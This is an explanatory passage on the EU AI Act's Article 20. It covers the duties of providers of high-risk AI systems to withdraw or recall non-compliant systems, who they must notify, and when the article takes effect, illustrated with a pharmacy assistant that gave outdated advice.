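The EU AI Act's recall rules apply to AI systems rather than to individual answers. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk AI system breaks the Act's rules must immediately bring it into compliance, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as the case requires (European Commission, *Article 20*, text as of 27 July 2026).

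In the Act, withdrawing a system means stopping its further supply. Recalling it means getting it back from the organisations that use it, taking it out of service, or disabling it. A provider could do both without contacting anyone who has a screenshot of an earlier answer.

Under Article 20, the provider must inform distributors and, where applicable, importers, its authorised representative and *deployers* (the organisations that use the system). If the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the cause and inform the authorities. A pharmacy that uses another company's assistant could therefore receive a notice, but the article does not require the provider or the pharmacy to notify the customers who received a particular answer.

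Article 20 does not yet apply. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20*, it takes effect on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for systems tied to products in Annex I. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that only a few of the Act's articles apply to products in Section B of Annex I, which include cars and aircraft.

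The pharmacy's assistant may not count as high-risk under the AI Act, depending on what its maker sells it to do. Even if it does, one outdated leaflet doesn't necessarily mean the system breaks the Act. A legal duty to warn customers about Monday's advice is more likely to come from the rules on medicines and pharmacists than from the GDPR or the AI Act.
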